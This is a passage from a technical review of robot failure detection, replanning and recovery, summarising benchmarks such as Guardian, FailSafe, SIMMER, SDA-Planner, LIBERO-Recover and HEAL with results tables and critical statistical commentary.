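UR5-Fail is probably the most relevant of these datasets for judging steps, because its failures happened while a robot was running on its own. The two models tied on it. Guardian's lead on RoboFail's 30 plans comes from a single plan.

Accuracy combines both kinds of error, but Pacaud and colleagues also report them separately for four test sets, two of them held out from their own dataset. Guardian accepted 91% of successful steps and detected 76% of failed ones. For the skill that succeeds 80% of the time, these rates would mean about 7 needless retries and 5 missed failures per 100 steps, and a 61% chance of getting through ten steps without a missed failure.

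Guardian detected 96% of cases where nothing had changed and 89% of imprecise grasps or pushes. It detected only 61% of cases where the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state. In one such case, the robot was supposed to put a pot below a stove burner. Guardian detected that the pot was at the correct burner, but not that it was above the burner instead of below it.

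Most of Guardian's errors began in its description of the images, which it writes before its verdict. That description was wrong in 68% to 93% of wrong verdicts, depending on the test set. Writing out the reasoning raised average accuracy on steps from 80% to 83% and lengthened each check from 0.7 to 4.3 seconds.

### Does a detector help the robot finish?

Pacaud and colleagues added Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model plans and a separate action policy moves the arm. When Guardian rejected a plan or a step, the system used Guardian's explanation to try again, up to three times. Over ten simulated tasks, average success rose from 45% to 54%. Guardian's underlying vision-language model, without training on failures, raised it to 49%, so almost half of the gain came from a basic detector and the chance to retry.

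The researchers then ran three tasks on a real arm: putting food in a box, arranging fruit on plates and stacking cups. In half of the runs, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working. Added together, the results are:

| Detector | Successes in 60 normal runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same model, not trained on failures | 28 | 25 |
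| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained detector helped a lot in disturbed runs but seems to have lowered success in normal ones, where fewer steps fail, so a larger share of its failure reports would be false. It had six fewer successes in 60 normal runs, which could be chance, although the score fell in all three tasks. Guardian helped in both conditions, but much more when people interfered.

### Unfamiliar robots and tasks

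A failure detector may do well on the robot it was trained with and much less well elsewhere. Le Fil Robotique's *RoboJev* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter detector fine-tuned on about 52,600 recorded attempts. On new recordings from a familiar type of robot, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%.

For unfamiliar robots and laboratories, the available measure is the probability that the detector scores a random success higher than a random failure. This was 0.993 on the familiar robot and 0.890 on unfamiliar robots and laboratories. The model RoboJev was built from reached 0.900 in those unfamiliar settings, so the extra training did not help there.

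Le Fil Robotique also summarises FailBench, a test of 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors were close to perfect when success meant visibly moving an object, but scored below 60% on assembly tasks in which parts press tightly together and failures are hard to see. When the images were ambiguous, detectors tended to report success, so they were more likely to miss a failure than to cause a needless retry. More reasoning did not remove this bias. Automatically cropping the image to the relevant area raised the best detector's score by 2.4 points. This is consistent with the results for Guardian, which had trouble with seeing rather than reasoning.

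In FailBench, models fine-tuned to detect failures did worse than both general models and the versions they were fine-tuned from. Guardian's results suggest that the variety of the training data matters. Pacaud and colleagues' model fell from 75% to 66% accuracy on RoboVQA when they trained it only on simulated failures, but rose to 85% when they added examples from real recordings.

### Sending a correction instead of a verdict

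A planner told only that a grasp failed still has to choose its next action, and an explanation in words may not be enough to guide the arm. Lin and colleagues note that "move left" doesn't specify how far the arm should move. Their system, FailSafe, pairs each failure with a corrective movement, given as numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening.

The researchers created training data by pushing successful simulated runs off course, either shifting, rotating or freezing the arm. For each failure, they computed movements leading back to the successful path, replayed the run with each one, and kept only the movements that let the robot complete the task. This gave 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections. They trained a vision-language model on these pairs and connected it to three vision-language-action models (VLAs). After every ten steps of the VLA's movement, the vision-language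 model checks for a developing failure, corrects the arm if necessary, and returns control to the VLA.

Lin and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 22.6% on average", which is in percentage points and applies only to OpenVLA, the weakest of the three vision-language-action models. The average covers three simulated tasks in which the robot had to pick up, push or stack a cube.

| VLA | Success alone | Success with FailSafe | Extra successes in 75 runs |
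|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 17 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 6 |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 3 |

The mean gain from FailSafe across the three VLAs is 11.5 points. OpenVLA had the most room to improve, and in the run the researchers examined closely, its arm was nearly frozen until a correction moved it. The researchers compared FailSafe only with no correction, so any nudge that frees a stuck arm might produce part of the gain.

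On unseen simulated runs, the trained model correctly distinguished failure from success 91% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL, always answered "no failure" and scored 24%, so about 76% of the cases were failures. A detector that always reported a failure would therefore have scored higher than GPT-4o and Gemini, but it would have rejected every successful step.

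FailSafe corrects the arm directly and sends nothing to a planner. It can reduce the number of failures a planner has to handle, but it corrects only movement errors, so it cannot help when the VLA reaches accurately for the wrong object.

### When the wording changes the verdict

A success detector receives a task description as well as images, so its verdict can depend on the description's wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured this effect in vision-language models that score a robot's progress. Researchers use such scores to train robots, but scoring progress requires much the same judgement as detecting success.

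The RoboRMBench benchmark has 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases change individual words or the sentence structure, and others rewrite the instruction in terms of the action or the goal. For the same robot behaviour, paraphrasing the instruction could alter the score substantially and even change the verdict from failure to success.

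The problem was widespread in both proprietary and open models, and it grew as the paraphrases differed more from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Models trained specifically to score robot recordings were much more stable. *GridWM-Judge* describes the same weakness in simple grid worlds, where verdicts also changed with the order of the evidence and the way the scene was drawn.

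In a robot with a separate planner, the planner usually writes the detector's text input. If the planner changes "dish" to "plate" because the action policy responds better to "plate", the detector's output may also change. A test with one wording per task would not reveal this. Developers could avoid the problem by giving the detector its own fixed sentence for each skill, but they would still have to check that each sentence works well.

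### Failures that appear only later

A plan can fail even when every step succeeds. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. A success detector would correctly accept each step, but the salad is unsafe to eat. This is a latent failure, an error that does not stop the plan when it happens but spoils the goal later. It is also irreversible, because the robot can no longer make the vegetables safe to serve raw. Forgetting to salt a soup is a latent failure too, but it is reversible because the robot can add the salt later.

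SIMMER is a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, defined by rules rather than images. Each action has effects and conditions that must hold before it starts. If a plan breaks a condition, for example by having the robot grab an egg when it has no free hand, the simulator immediately records a failure. It also tracks less obvious effects, such as contamination passing from meat to a board and then to a tomato. At the end, it checks for contaminated food, unwashed ingredients and appliances left on.

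In March 2026, Lu and colleagues had six language models write plans for 100 cooking tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 error-free plans, while GPT-5.4 had 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 11. Latent failures appeared in 56% of GPT-5.4's plans, the highest share of any model, and in 29% of Claude's, the lowest. The researchers describe most latent failures as irreversible, which was true for four of the models, but the share was just under half for GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

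The table also compares methods of using GPT-5.4. Only two of them, Inner Monologue and ReAct (both from 2022), gave the planner feedback, in the form of an update from the simulated kitchen after every step.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans free of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
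| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Review and correct a draft | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Simulate consequences before each action | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Step-by-step feedback removed nearly all the immediate failures but increased the latent ones. The updates contained no sign of a latent failure, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the actions added during replanning gave the planner more chances to cause one.

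The most successful method prompts the model to check, before committing to each action, what the robot is holding, whether the action is possible, what it will change, and whether it creates a hidden hazard. In one task, GPT-5.4's original plan had the robot handle raw bacon, then touch bread with unwashed hands, and leave the stove on. With the new prompt, the robot handled the bread and cheese before the bacon and turned off the stove.

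This method cut latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of Claude's plans with at least one latent failure fell much less, from 29% to 20%. Weaker models improved less, and Llama 3.3's latent failures fell only from 1.09 to 0.92 per plan.

Part of the improvement may come from more reasoning in general. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort for the original plans and high effort for the new method, and turned on Claude's extended thinking only for the new method.

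The prompt also names several of the hazards the benchmark scores, including the shared cutting board. When the researchers tested the prompt's parts separately on GPT-5.4, tracking the kitchen's state left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13 per plan, while the safety checks alone reduced them to 0.55. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model which dangers to look for, so the method may help less with hazards the prompt doesn't list.

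## Replanning and recovery after a failed step

In 2022, Huang and colleagues tested Inner Monologue, a Google system that turned feedback into text for its planner, in 120 trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The language model PaLM planned how to carry out requests such as "put a coke in the top drawer" using a library of trained skills. In some trials, a person made a skill fail by interfering while it was running, so the planner had to repeat the skill or choose a different one.

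The comparison system was SayCan, whose language model received no feedback about whether a step had worked.

| Condition | Tasks | SayCan | With success feedback | With success and object feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Picking up objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Undisturbed | Fetching and carrying | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Undisturbed | Using drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
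| Disturbed | Picking up objects | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Disturbed | Fetching and carrying | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Disturbed | Using drawers | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

Under disturbance, SayCan succeeded in 0 to 12.5% of trials and the full system in 33 to 75%. The 120 trials are spread across all 18 cells of the table, about seven per cell on average, so the overall pattern is much more reliable than any single percentage.

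People supplied the object feedback by telling the planner what the robot's camera could see, so the last column shows what the planner could do with an almost perfect description of the scene. When the researchers tried two automatic recognisers on ten representative runs, the more accurate one missed 28% of the objects. The success detector was automatic, so the "success feedback" column, which shows 25 to 44% under disturbance, is a better guide to what the robot could have done alone.

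Feedback reduced planning failures but introduced new errors because the detector was sometimes wrong. The planner also sometimes ignored the feedback and chose skills for objects that were not there.

A smaller experiment used a real arm at a table and automatic recognition throughout. The robot had to finish a tower of three blocks or sort fruit and bottles onto separate plates, and the researchers added random errors to its grasping position. In 20 runs of each version, the robot succeeded 20% of the time with one look at the scene and no later feedback, 45% with updated object lists, 40% with reports of whether an action had succeeded, and 90% with both. An updated list could reveal a block that had been hidden at the start, and a report of failure prompted the planner to repeat a missed grasp.

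A report on the latest step can miss damage to earlier work, such as a tower the arm knocks over while reaching for another block. In simulation, Huang and colleagues replaced such reports with a list of the subgoals currently met. The success rate rose from 10% to 26% for stacking all the blocks and from 70% to 82% for putting blocks in matching bowls.

A bare report of failure also omits the cause. In one demonstration, the robot could not lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy. After a person pointed out the weight, the planner proposed finding a lighter block. Without that hint, trying again would have been just as reasonable, since the grasp might have slipped.

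### Replanning after a failure, and replanning more often

Wang and colleagues studied replanning with three models from 2025 on four simulated tasks, each with 50 random starting layouts. The tasks were to pack cubes into a basket, pack household objects, sort fruit from other objects, and make a fruit salad. Each task had rules, mostly about order, such as placing the baseball immediately before or after the tuna can. The robot achieved the goal if it placed every object successfully, and completed the task if it also followed the rules.

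The simplest closed-loop planner started with the open-loop planner's plan but could write one new plan if a step failed. The option to replan once raised goal achievement in all 12 combinations of model and task, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Seven of the 12 gains were statistically significant.

Task completion rose less, by about 15 points on average. With GPT-4.1-mini on the fruit-sorting task, goal achievement rose from 69% to 96% but completion only from 8.3% to 8.9%. The difference arises because the planner makes a new plan only when a step fails. If it chooses a position where the arm or the object would hit something, the motion-planning software rejects the step, and the planner can try other coordinates. But every step runs normally when the planner puts objects in the wrong order, so it doesn't replan.

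Most of these failures are therefore planning mistakes rather than errors by the arm. The researchers also excluded trials in which the motion-planning software malfunctioned. Replanning helped even though only the robot moved things in the scene.

They then varied the control horizon, which changed how often the planner replanned. All three closed-loop planners in this table also replanned after a failed step. The averages are over the 12 combinations.

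| When the planner replans | Average task completion |
|---|---|
| Never (open loop) | 25% |
| Only after a failure | 40% |
| Halfway through the task | 50% |
| Every two steps | 55% |

Replanning every two steps gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter control horizon does not meaningfully improve performance and advise developers to replan only as often as the task requires.

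The evidence for "no meaningful benefit" is weaker than the phrase suggests. With 50 runs per planner, a difference between success rates near 50% has to be about 20 percentage points to reach significance. If the control horizon made no difference, each of the three settings should have come first in about four of the 12 combinations, but one came first in ten. However, the researchers let planners with shorter horizons write more plans in total, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts after failures.

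Frequent replanning can also lower success rates. Llama 4 Maverick completed the cube task in 80% of runs when it replanned only after failures, but in 31% when it replanned every two steps. Its final plans followed the rules at least as often under the more frequent schedule, so the drop came from placing the cubes badly. A new plan can fix an error, but it can also replace good coordinates with bad ones.

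### Showing the planner its previous plan

Wang and colleagues also removed the record of the previous plan and its results from the two planners that replanned most often. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the planners completed more tasks with the record than without it, by an average of 28.2 points, and 13 of those 21 differences were significant. Across all 24 comparisons, the average gain from having the record was about 24 points.

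Without the record, one bad plan can undo the progress made by several good ones. If each plan has a 90% chance of being sound, a task that needs six plans in a row will get six sound ones only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). When Gemini 2.5 Flash replanned every two steps in the cube task, it completed 78% of runs with the record and 18% without it.

Giving the planner its old plan also made it more likely to keep earlier errors. Wang and colleagues counted how often a new plan fixed a broken rule, as a share of possible fixes. When GPT-4.1-mini replanned every two steps in the cube task, it made 24% of possible fixes with the old plan and 77% without it. Planners without the old plan fixed a larger share of errors in 16 of the 24 comparisons, although only six of those differences were significant. But in 21 comparisons, they also broke rules that their previous plans had followed more often than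 planners with the old plan did, by an average of 7 points.

Whether the old plan helps therefore depends partly on how good it is. On the fruit-sorting task, GPT-4.1-mini's first plan followed the rules only 10% of the time. When it replanned every two steps, it completed 7 of 39 valid runs with the old plan and 13 of 40 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the expectation that a planner does better without a bad plan.

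The planners without the old plan also lacked the notes on which steps had failed, so the experiment changed two things at once. Some of the benefit probably comes from those notes. Testing a third version, with the notes but not the old plan, would show how much, and that version might be less prone to repeating errors.

### Repairing part of a plan or rewriting all of it

If an earlier step left a robot holding a pan, it can't pick up a tomato, and trying the grasp again won't help. *SDA-PLANNER* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that traces a failure back to its cause and repairs only the affected part of the plan.

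The system keeps a graph of what each action requires and what it changes. "Pick up", for example, requires the robot to be near the object with an empty hand, and afterwards the hand is full. When a step fails, the system checks each of its requirements. If all of them hold, it adds new steps from the current point. If one does not, the system finds the step that last made it false:

source step = the latest step *t* before the failure such that the requirement held after step *t* − 1 but not after step *t*

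In one example, the robot tries to pick up the tomato at step 7, and the system traces the problem to step 3, when the robot picked up the pan. The repair starts at step 2, because that step was only "find the pan", and runs to step 8, because that step also involves the pan or the tomato. The language model suggests corrective actions, and a search program combines them with the original steps in an order that satisfies every requirement.

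The robot then undoes what it can, here by closing the fridge and putting down the pan, and carries out the repaired steps from step 2. The system leaves any irreversible action the robot has already taken out of the new run.

Shen and colleagues compared this approach with others on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks such as slicing bread and chilling it in the fridge. All four planners in the table used GPT-4o-mini and the same software to carry out their steps.

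| Response to a failed step | Tasks completed | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Write new steps from the current point | 35.7% | 3.6 |
| Try another branch of a plan tree written at the start | 36.5% | – |
| Rewrite the whole plan and start again | 39.3% | 2.2 |
| Repair the affected part | 41.3% | 3.1 |

Partial repair did best, beating a full rewrite by only 2 points and replanning from the current point by 5.6, though the researchers used a single random seed. A planner that starts from the current point could also decide to put down the pan, but it first has to work out that the robot's full hand caused the failure. The repair system gets that diagnosis from its graph.

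After the full-rewrite planner wrote a new plan, the researchers reset the scene by hand, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to put everything back itself, and it couldn't unslice bread. Full rewriting would probably do worse without the reset, so the 2-point gap may understate the practical benefit of partial repair. Wang and colleagues' planners didn't need a reset because they rewrote the whole plan from the current state of the scene.

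The diagnosis relies on knowing what the earlier steps achieved, which the system infers from the actions it has carried out. If the robot dropped the pan and the success detector missed it, the record would still show the pan in the robot's hand. The system could then trace a later failure to the wrong step, so its repairs depend on the detector's accuracy.

### Adding symbolic checks to a language planner

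Another way to handle impossible steps is to check each one before the robot tries it. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, combined a language model with a classical solver, the kind of search program that LLM+P uses. An engineer first writes down what each action requires and what it changes. The system then repeats four stages:

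1. The language model turns the request into a formal goal.
2. The solver looks for a complete plan that reaches the goal, and the robot carries it out if there is one.
3. If the solver finds no plan, or a step fails unexpectedly, the language model receives a description of the problem and proposes one next action.
4. The solver checks whether that action is possible yet. If it isn't, the solver looks for a short sequence of steps that would make it possible, such as walking to an object before picking it up.

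Combining the two planners helps because the solver prevents many of the language model's impossible steps, and the language model takes over when something happens that the engineer's description does not include.

The system completed all ten tasks in tests on Boston Dynamics' robot Spot, with an arm attached. A planner with only the language model (GPT-4o) completed 50%, one with only the solver completed 30%, and the language model with checks but no complete plans from the solver completed 70%. In one task, the robot had to ask a person about a missing bag, and the person wanted a drink in exchange. The solver alone failed because nobody could have written the person's reply into its rules in advance.

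Each method attempted each task once, so those percentages represent 10, 5, 3 and 7 successes. By the Wilson method, 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and 5 out of 10 with anything from 24% to 76%. The full system succeeded on five tasks where the language model alone failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favour the same method in about one experiment in 16.

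The individual results suggest that chance played a part. The version with checks alone failed three tasks, all of which the plain language model completed. The checks could have caused those failures, but with only one attempt at each task, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

Byrd and colleagues' larger tests in simulation support the main finding more strongly. On 134 text-based household tasks, GPT-4o completed 62% alone, 97% with the checks, and 98.5% with the full system. On 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action, it completed 31%, 75% and 94% respectively. The solver found complete plans for nearly all of the easier tasks but almost never for the harder ones. On the harder tasks, the language model chose about 64% of the actions and the checks supplied most of the rest. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system completed one fewer of the harder tasks than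 the checks alone.

In the simulated tests, the solver received the true state of the scene, which no real robot has. The researchers also didn't deliberately make Spot's skills fail. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that checks prevent impossible steps than that they help a robot recover after dropping something.

### Whether the robot can carry out the repair

A planner can propose a correct repair that the action policy can't carry out. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well action policies finish a task from a state in which an earlier attempt had gone wrong. There is no separate planner, so the policy receives the original instruction and has to work out the repair itself.

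The researchers let several policies attempt the 130 LIBERO tasks without interference. When an attempt failed, a vision-language model located the moment of failure in the video, and the researchers retrieved the positions of the robot and objects at that moment from the simulator. People with experience operating robots checked the model's classification of each failure. This produced 2,178 starting states at four levels of difficulty. The averages in the table give equal weight to each of six policies and four groups of tasks.

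| Level | What the robot must do | Example | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action | A grasp misses and the object stays where it was | 33% |
| 2 | Adapt the action | A moka pot has fallen on its side and needs a different grasp | 22% |
| 3 | Restore an object first | A failed grasp has displaced a bowl, which the robot must reposition before continuing | 14% |
| 4 | Clear an obstruction | A bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle | 3% |

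All six policies succeeded less than half as often from these failure states as in ordinary runs. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO runs but recovered in only 23.0% of runs from the failure states. GR00T N1.5, another VLA, completed 86.5% and recovered in 17.8%. Policies that did better on ordinary tasks did not always recover better. On the largest group of tasks, the WAM Wan2-Policy beat GR00T by 14.4 points in ordinary runs but trailed it by 5 points after failures.

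At level 4, no policy scored above 12.4% in any group, and all six scored zero in the largest group. In the wine-bottle example, the policy reached straight for the bottle and pushed the bowl into a worse position. It needed to move the bowl aside first, a step not included in the instruction. A separate planner might help by giving that move as its own step, but the benchmark does not test this, and the action policy would still have to carry out the step from an unfamiliar position.

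In LIBERO-Spatial, policies did slightly better at level 3 than at level 2, an exception to the pattern in the averages. The published results also give π0 and OpenVLA-OFT identical scores in 7 of 16 cells, including all four levels of the largest group. That is hard to explain by chance and may be a reporting error, so small differences between policies in these results mean little.

### Three measures of recovery

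Liu and colleagues use three formulas. The recovery success rate is the share of runs from failure states that reach the original goal:

recovery success rate = successful runs / all runs from failure states

Recovery degradation compares success before and after the failure:

recovery degradation = 1 − (success after + ε) / (success before + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On LIBERO-Goal, average success fell from 35.5% before the failure to 4.0% after it, a degradation of 1 − 4.0/35.5, or 0.89. On LIBERO-Spatial, it fell from 15.0% to 6.7%, a degradation of 0.55. The smaller degradation on LIBERO-Spatial partly reflects its low success rate before the failure.

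Recovery consistency measures how evenly a policy recovers across tasks:

recovery consistency = 1 − standard deviation of the recovery rates for each task

The two WAMs scored highest on consistency, at 0.88 and 0.87. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to predict how actions change a scene makes recovery more stable. A simpler possible explanation is that these policies recovered less often. A policy that never recovers has no variation between tasks and gets a perfect consistency score of 1, while one that recovers 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another scores only 0.7, even though it is the better policy. The researchers warn that a policy failing nearly everywhere can score well, and advise reading consistency alongside the success rate.

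### Shorter action chunks and recovery training

Recovery became less likely as the policies executed more commands between observations. Liu and colleagues varied this number, the chunk length, from 4 to 32. Success fell in all four groups of tasks as chunks got longer, usually most sharply at the longer lengths. At 20 commands a second, a policy with chunks of 4 gets a new observation every 0.2 seconds, and one with chunks of 32 every 1.6 seconds. If a grasp misses early in a long chunk, the arm may move its empty gripper most of the way to the plate before the policy receives an image of the mistake.

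However, checking the scene more often does not determine what a policy should do. The researchers also observed policies that kept moving an empty gripper towards the plate after missing a bowl. More frequent planning would not fix this either, because the planner still has to wait for the current movement to end.

To test whether training on recoveries helps, the researchers had four people operate the simulated robot by hand and record 3,184 successful recoveries from 413 failure states. They added these recoveries to the ordinary demonstrations, and the recoveries made up about 40% of the resulting training images. They excluded the 413 failure states from the test.

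| Policy | Recovery, original | Recovery, with extra training | Ordinary tasks, original | Ordinary tasks, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

Recovery improved by only 2 to 3 points, and the training barely improved performance on ordinary tasks. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on those, but GR00T still failed 13.5% of the time, and some of those failures should have been recoverable. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies learned how to act when they start in a failed state, but not how to recognise one that develops during their own movements. The demonstrations begin after the mistake, so they don't show how to notice it and change course.

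The extra training also did not fix inflexible grasping. A policy still approached a fallen moka pot as if the pot were upright. Fallen objects vary a lot in position and angle, so 413 starting states may be too few to cover them.

The evidence that giving policies earlier images of the task helps them recover is mixed. The researchers also report gains from this method, with recovery rates of 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 18.9% for GR00T, but according to the paper's description of the training, these versions had received the recovery demonstrations too. Compared with the policies that had the demonstrations but no earlier images, OpenVLA-OFT gained 1.4 points and GR00T lost 2.3.

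### Are these failures unusually hard?

Liu and colleagues collected states in which policies had already failed, and counted a state as a failure only if continuing would not complete the task. The test therefore excludes mistakes that a policy corrects right away, such as missing a banana and then grasping it on the next try. This probably makes recovery in the test harder than recovery from an average mistake.

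Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes and easily corrects 60 of them. The benchmark includes only the other 40, and the policy recovers from 8 of those. It scores 20% on the benchmark, although it recovered from 68% of its mistakes overall. The benchmark can't be used to calculate the overall rate because it leaves out the easy corrections.

Success rates before the failure were also low, averaging only 15% to 38% depending on the group of tasks, although most of these policies complete the large majority of ordinary runs. Some of the layouts may have been difficult from the start, or the arm may already have been moving toward a failure. If so, part of the poor performance after a failure has little to do with recovery.

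The test procedure adds difficulties. The researchers shifted loose objects by up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction and began half of the runs with the gripper fully closed, which they describe as abnormal. A closed gripper is common after a missed grasp, but the researchers imposed it regardless of what had happened in the original run. Some of the states came from policies that had already received recovery training, so they are failures that such training did not prevent.

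None of this makes the test invalid. Each state had to be recoverable, and human operators completed thousands of recoveries from a sample of them. The selection is also relevant to robots with planners, because the planner mostly has to deal with mistakes that the action policy has not corrected. The low scores reasonably estimate how well policies handle those mistakes on their own, but not how often robots recover from mistakes in general.

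### Recovery on a low-cost robot

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) measured recovery during ordinary attempts by a real robot. The SO-101 is a cheap, open-source arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints, so small errors happen often. They trained four action policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran 20 trials of each policy on each task, 320 in total. They counted a recovery when the policy restored a workable state after a failure and continued without help.

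| Policy | Tasks completed | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.3% | 8 of 26 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 51.3% | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 33.8% | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 of 31 | 3.2% |

Wall-X is another VLA, and ACT is an imitation-trained policy without vision-language pretraining. The counts are too small to rank π0.5 above Wall-X with confidence. It is also unclear what counted as an opportunity to recover. ACT failed all 20 trials of a colour-sorting task, but Yu and Qiu recorded only seven opportunities there.

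Recovery mattered most in the task of packing several snacks into a box, where one mistake could ruin a long trial. π0.5 completed 11 of 20 trials and recovered from mistakes six times, while Wall-X completed six trials and recovered five times. If each recovery occurred in a different successful trial, more than half of π0.5's successes and nearly all of Wall-X's depended on recovering from a mistake. ACT and SmolVLA had 33 opportunities to recover between them but never did, and each completed two trials.

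In more than 90% of each policy's failed trials, the arm repeated movements without making progress. The policies differed more in how often they continued as if a failed action had worked, for example by moving to the box after dropping the snack, which happened in 98% of ACT's failed trials and 46% of π0.5's. Because the arm often retried in much the same way, a planner that responds to a failure by sending the same step again may produce the same movement, unless it changes the instruction or first moves the arm somewhere else.

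## When objects are missing, unusable or moved

A robot can fail without making a mistake if the scene is not what the request assumes. There may be no plate, the microwave may be in use, or someone may move the banana while the arm is reaching for it. Missing or unusable objects are mainly a problem for the planner, because the plan has to change, while an object that moves during a grasp is mainly a problem for the action policy.

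### Requests the scene cannot satisfy

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested whether planners notice that a request does not fit the scene. They gave language models a household task and a list of the objects in the scene. The model had to write a formal goal, such as having the clothes inside the washing machine, which other software could then use to plan the steps. The researchers took their prompts from an existing benchmark with two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and changed them in four ways to make 2,574 test prompts:

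- They added a distractor to the request, such as a warning not to bump into a printer when the scene has no printer.
- They replaced names in the scene list with synonyms, so that the request says "bucket" and the list says "pail".
- They removed something the task needs from the list.
- They swapped the whole list for one from an unrelated scene, which contains nothing the task needs.

The original goal is still correct after the first two changes, but the researchers wanted the model to produce no goal after the last two.

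The researchers scored invented objects in two ways. The first score is the share of objects in the answer that are not in the scene. The second is the share of absent objects chosen by the researchers that the answer mentions. Suppose the chosen absent objects are a washing machine and soap, and the model's goal mentions clothes, a basket and a washing machine. The first score is then 33% and the second is 50%. A model can lower the first score, but not the second, by mentioning more objects that are in the scene. The table shows the second score for VirtualHome.

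| Model | Distractor | Synonyms | Object removed | Contradictory scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% | 21.8% | 46.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 27.0% | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 36.6% | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 7.8% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 20.1% |

The strongest models ignored nearly all the distractors but often invented objects that the task needed. Invented objects were much rarer in BEHAVIOR, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash invented none in contradictory scenes. The researchers point out that BEHAVIOR's task descriptions are already close to formal goals, while a VirtualHome request such as writing an email requires the model to work out which objects are involved.

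Some of the invented objects are harmless. One model responded to the printer warning with a goal of not touching the printer, which a robot will always meet in a room without one. A model that writes the synonym "bucket" for "pail" has identified the right object, but the next piece of software may not recognise the name.

Software can also catch invented names by comparing the goal with the scene list. Llama 3 8B's score for contradictory scenes fell from 66% to 59% when the researchers told it only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene, and to 25% when they named the missing objects.

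A name check can't catch a goal that uses real objects for the wrong purpose. Asked to turn on a missing washing machine, one model turned on the shower. Asked to pick up a cat and stroke it, another wrote that there was no cat and planned to pick up some trousers instead. Counting only answers without invented objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or gave an empty goal in 74% of its answers to contradictory scenes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 43% and Llama 3.3 70B in 19%. When the researchers removed only some of the objects, the highest rate was 20%, and Claude's was 6%.

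Refusal rates after an object is removed are low partly because of the scoring. If the soap is missing, a person might ask where it is or run the wash without it, but the test counts only an empty goal or a refusal as correct. The test also treats the scene list as complete, but a real robot may not see soap that is in a cupboard. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the planners now in use.

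The researchers also ran a small test of three vision-language models with distractors. The models invented objects in 24% to 36% of cases when given both an image and the list, 30% to 41% with the list alone, and 32% to 47% with the image alone.

### Refusing, substituting or asking

*HEAL* counts it as a failure when a planner substitutes another object, such as running the shower to do the laundry. *AdaPlanBench* rewards a planner for finding a steamer when the house has no iron. The two are compatible because a steamer does remove wrinkles, whereas a shower does not do the laundry. A planner therefore has to check whether a possible substitute serves the purpose of the request.

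If nothing in the scene serves that purpose, the planner should refuse and tell the user what is missing, ideally after the robot has checked any likely places it hasn't yet seen. If one object clearly does, the planner can propose it: "There's no plate. Shall I use the bowl?" It could also go ahead without an answer if a wrong guess would be easy to undo, such as putting a banana in the wrong dish. If several objects would do and the user might care which, or if a mistake would have serious consequences, the planner should ask.

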